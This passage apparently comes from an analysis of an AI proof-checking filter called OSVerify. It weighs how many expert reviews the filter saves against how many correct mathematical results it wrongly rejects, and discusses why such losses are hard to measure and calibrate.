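| 10% | 39% | 417 | 45 |

The filter roughly halves the experts' work, but only about one in ten of the results it passes is right, so a developer can't take a pass to mean that a result is probably correct.

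Allowing a 5% loss instead of none saves about 75 reviews and loses two or three correct results. This saves roughly 30 reviews, or 45 person-days at First Proof's pace, per correct result lost. The saving may be worthwhile if the results are minor lemmas, but probably not if one of them could settle a famous conjecture. Going from 5% to 10% is harder to justify because it saves only about 12 reviews per correct result lost. These figures are rough, especially for the 0% setting, where the false accept rate had a standard deviation of 15 points across resamples.

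The true losses could also be larger than the limits. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions on which they reported results, and they did not address how to calibrate a threshold for new results. According to Liu, the First Proof test contained only 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit allowed one loss. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, losing one solution in 35 would be consistent with a true loss rate of up to 13%.

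The filter may also lose some kinds of results more often than others, which an average loss rate would not show. The strict step-by-step verifier that Sun tested on First Proof solutions rejected valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. A verifier might similarly reject unfamiliar arguments more often than routine ones. If so, a filter that loses 5% of results overall could lose a much larger share of the most original ones.

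OSVerify can find errors that other checks miss. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, in which 12 rounds of review by frontier models found no error but OSVerify found one. Liu co-wrote both the draft and the OSVerify paper. This case suggests that the method can help a careful author, but it doesn't show how often the method misses an error or rejects a correct proof.

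Those losses are hard to measure on new results. At the 5% setting, the filter would reject about 553 of the 1,000 results, including only two or three correct ones. If experts refereed a random 100 of the rejected results, they would probably find no correct ones. The developer can add results known to be correct, such as refereed theorems not yet published, and count how many the filter rejects. But this measures losses only among results people have already found and checked, and the filter may treat a new kind of argument differently.
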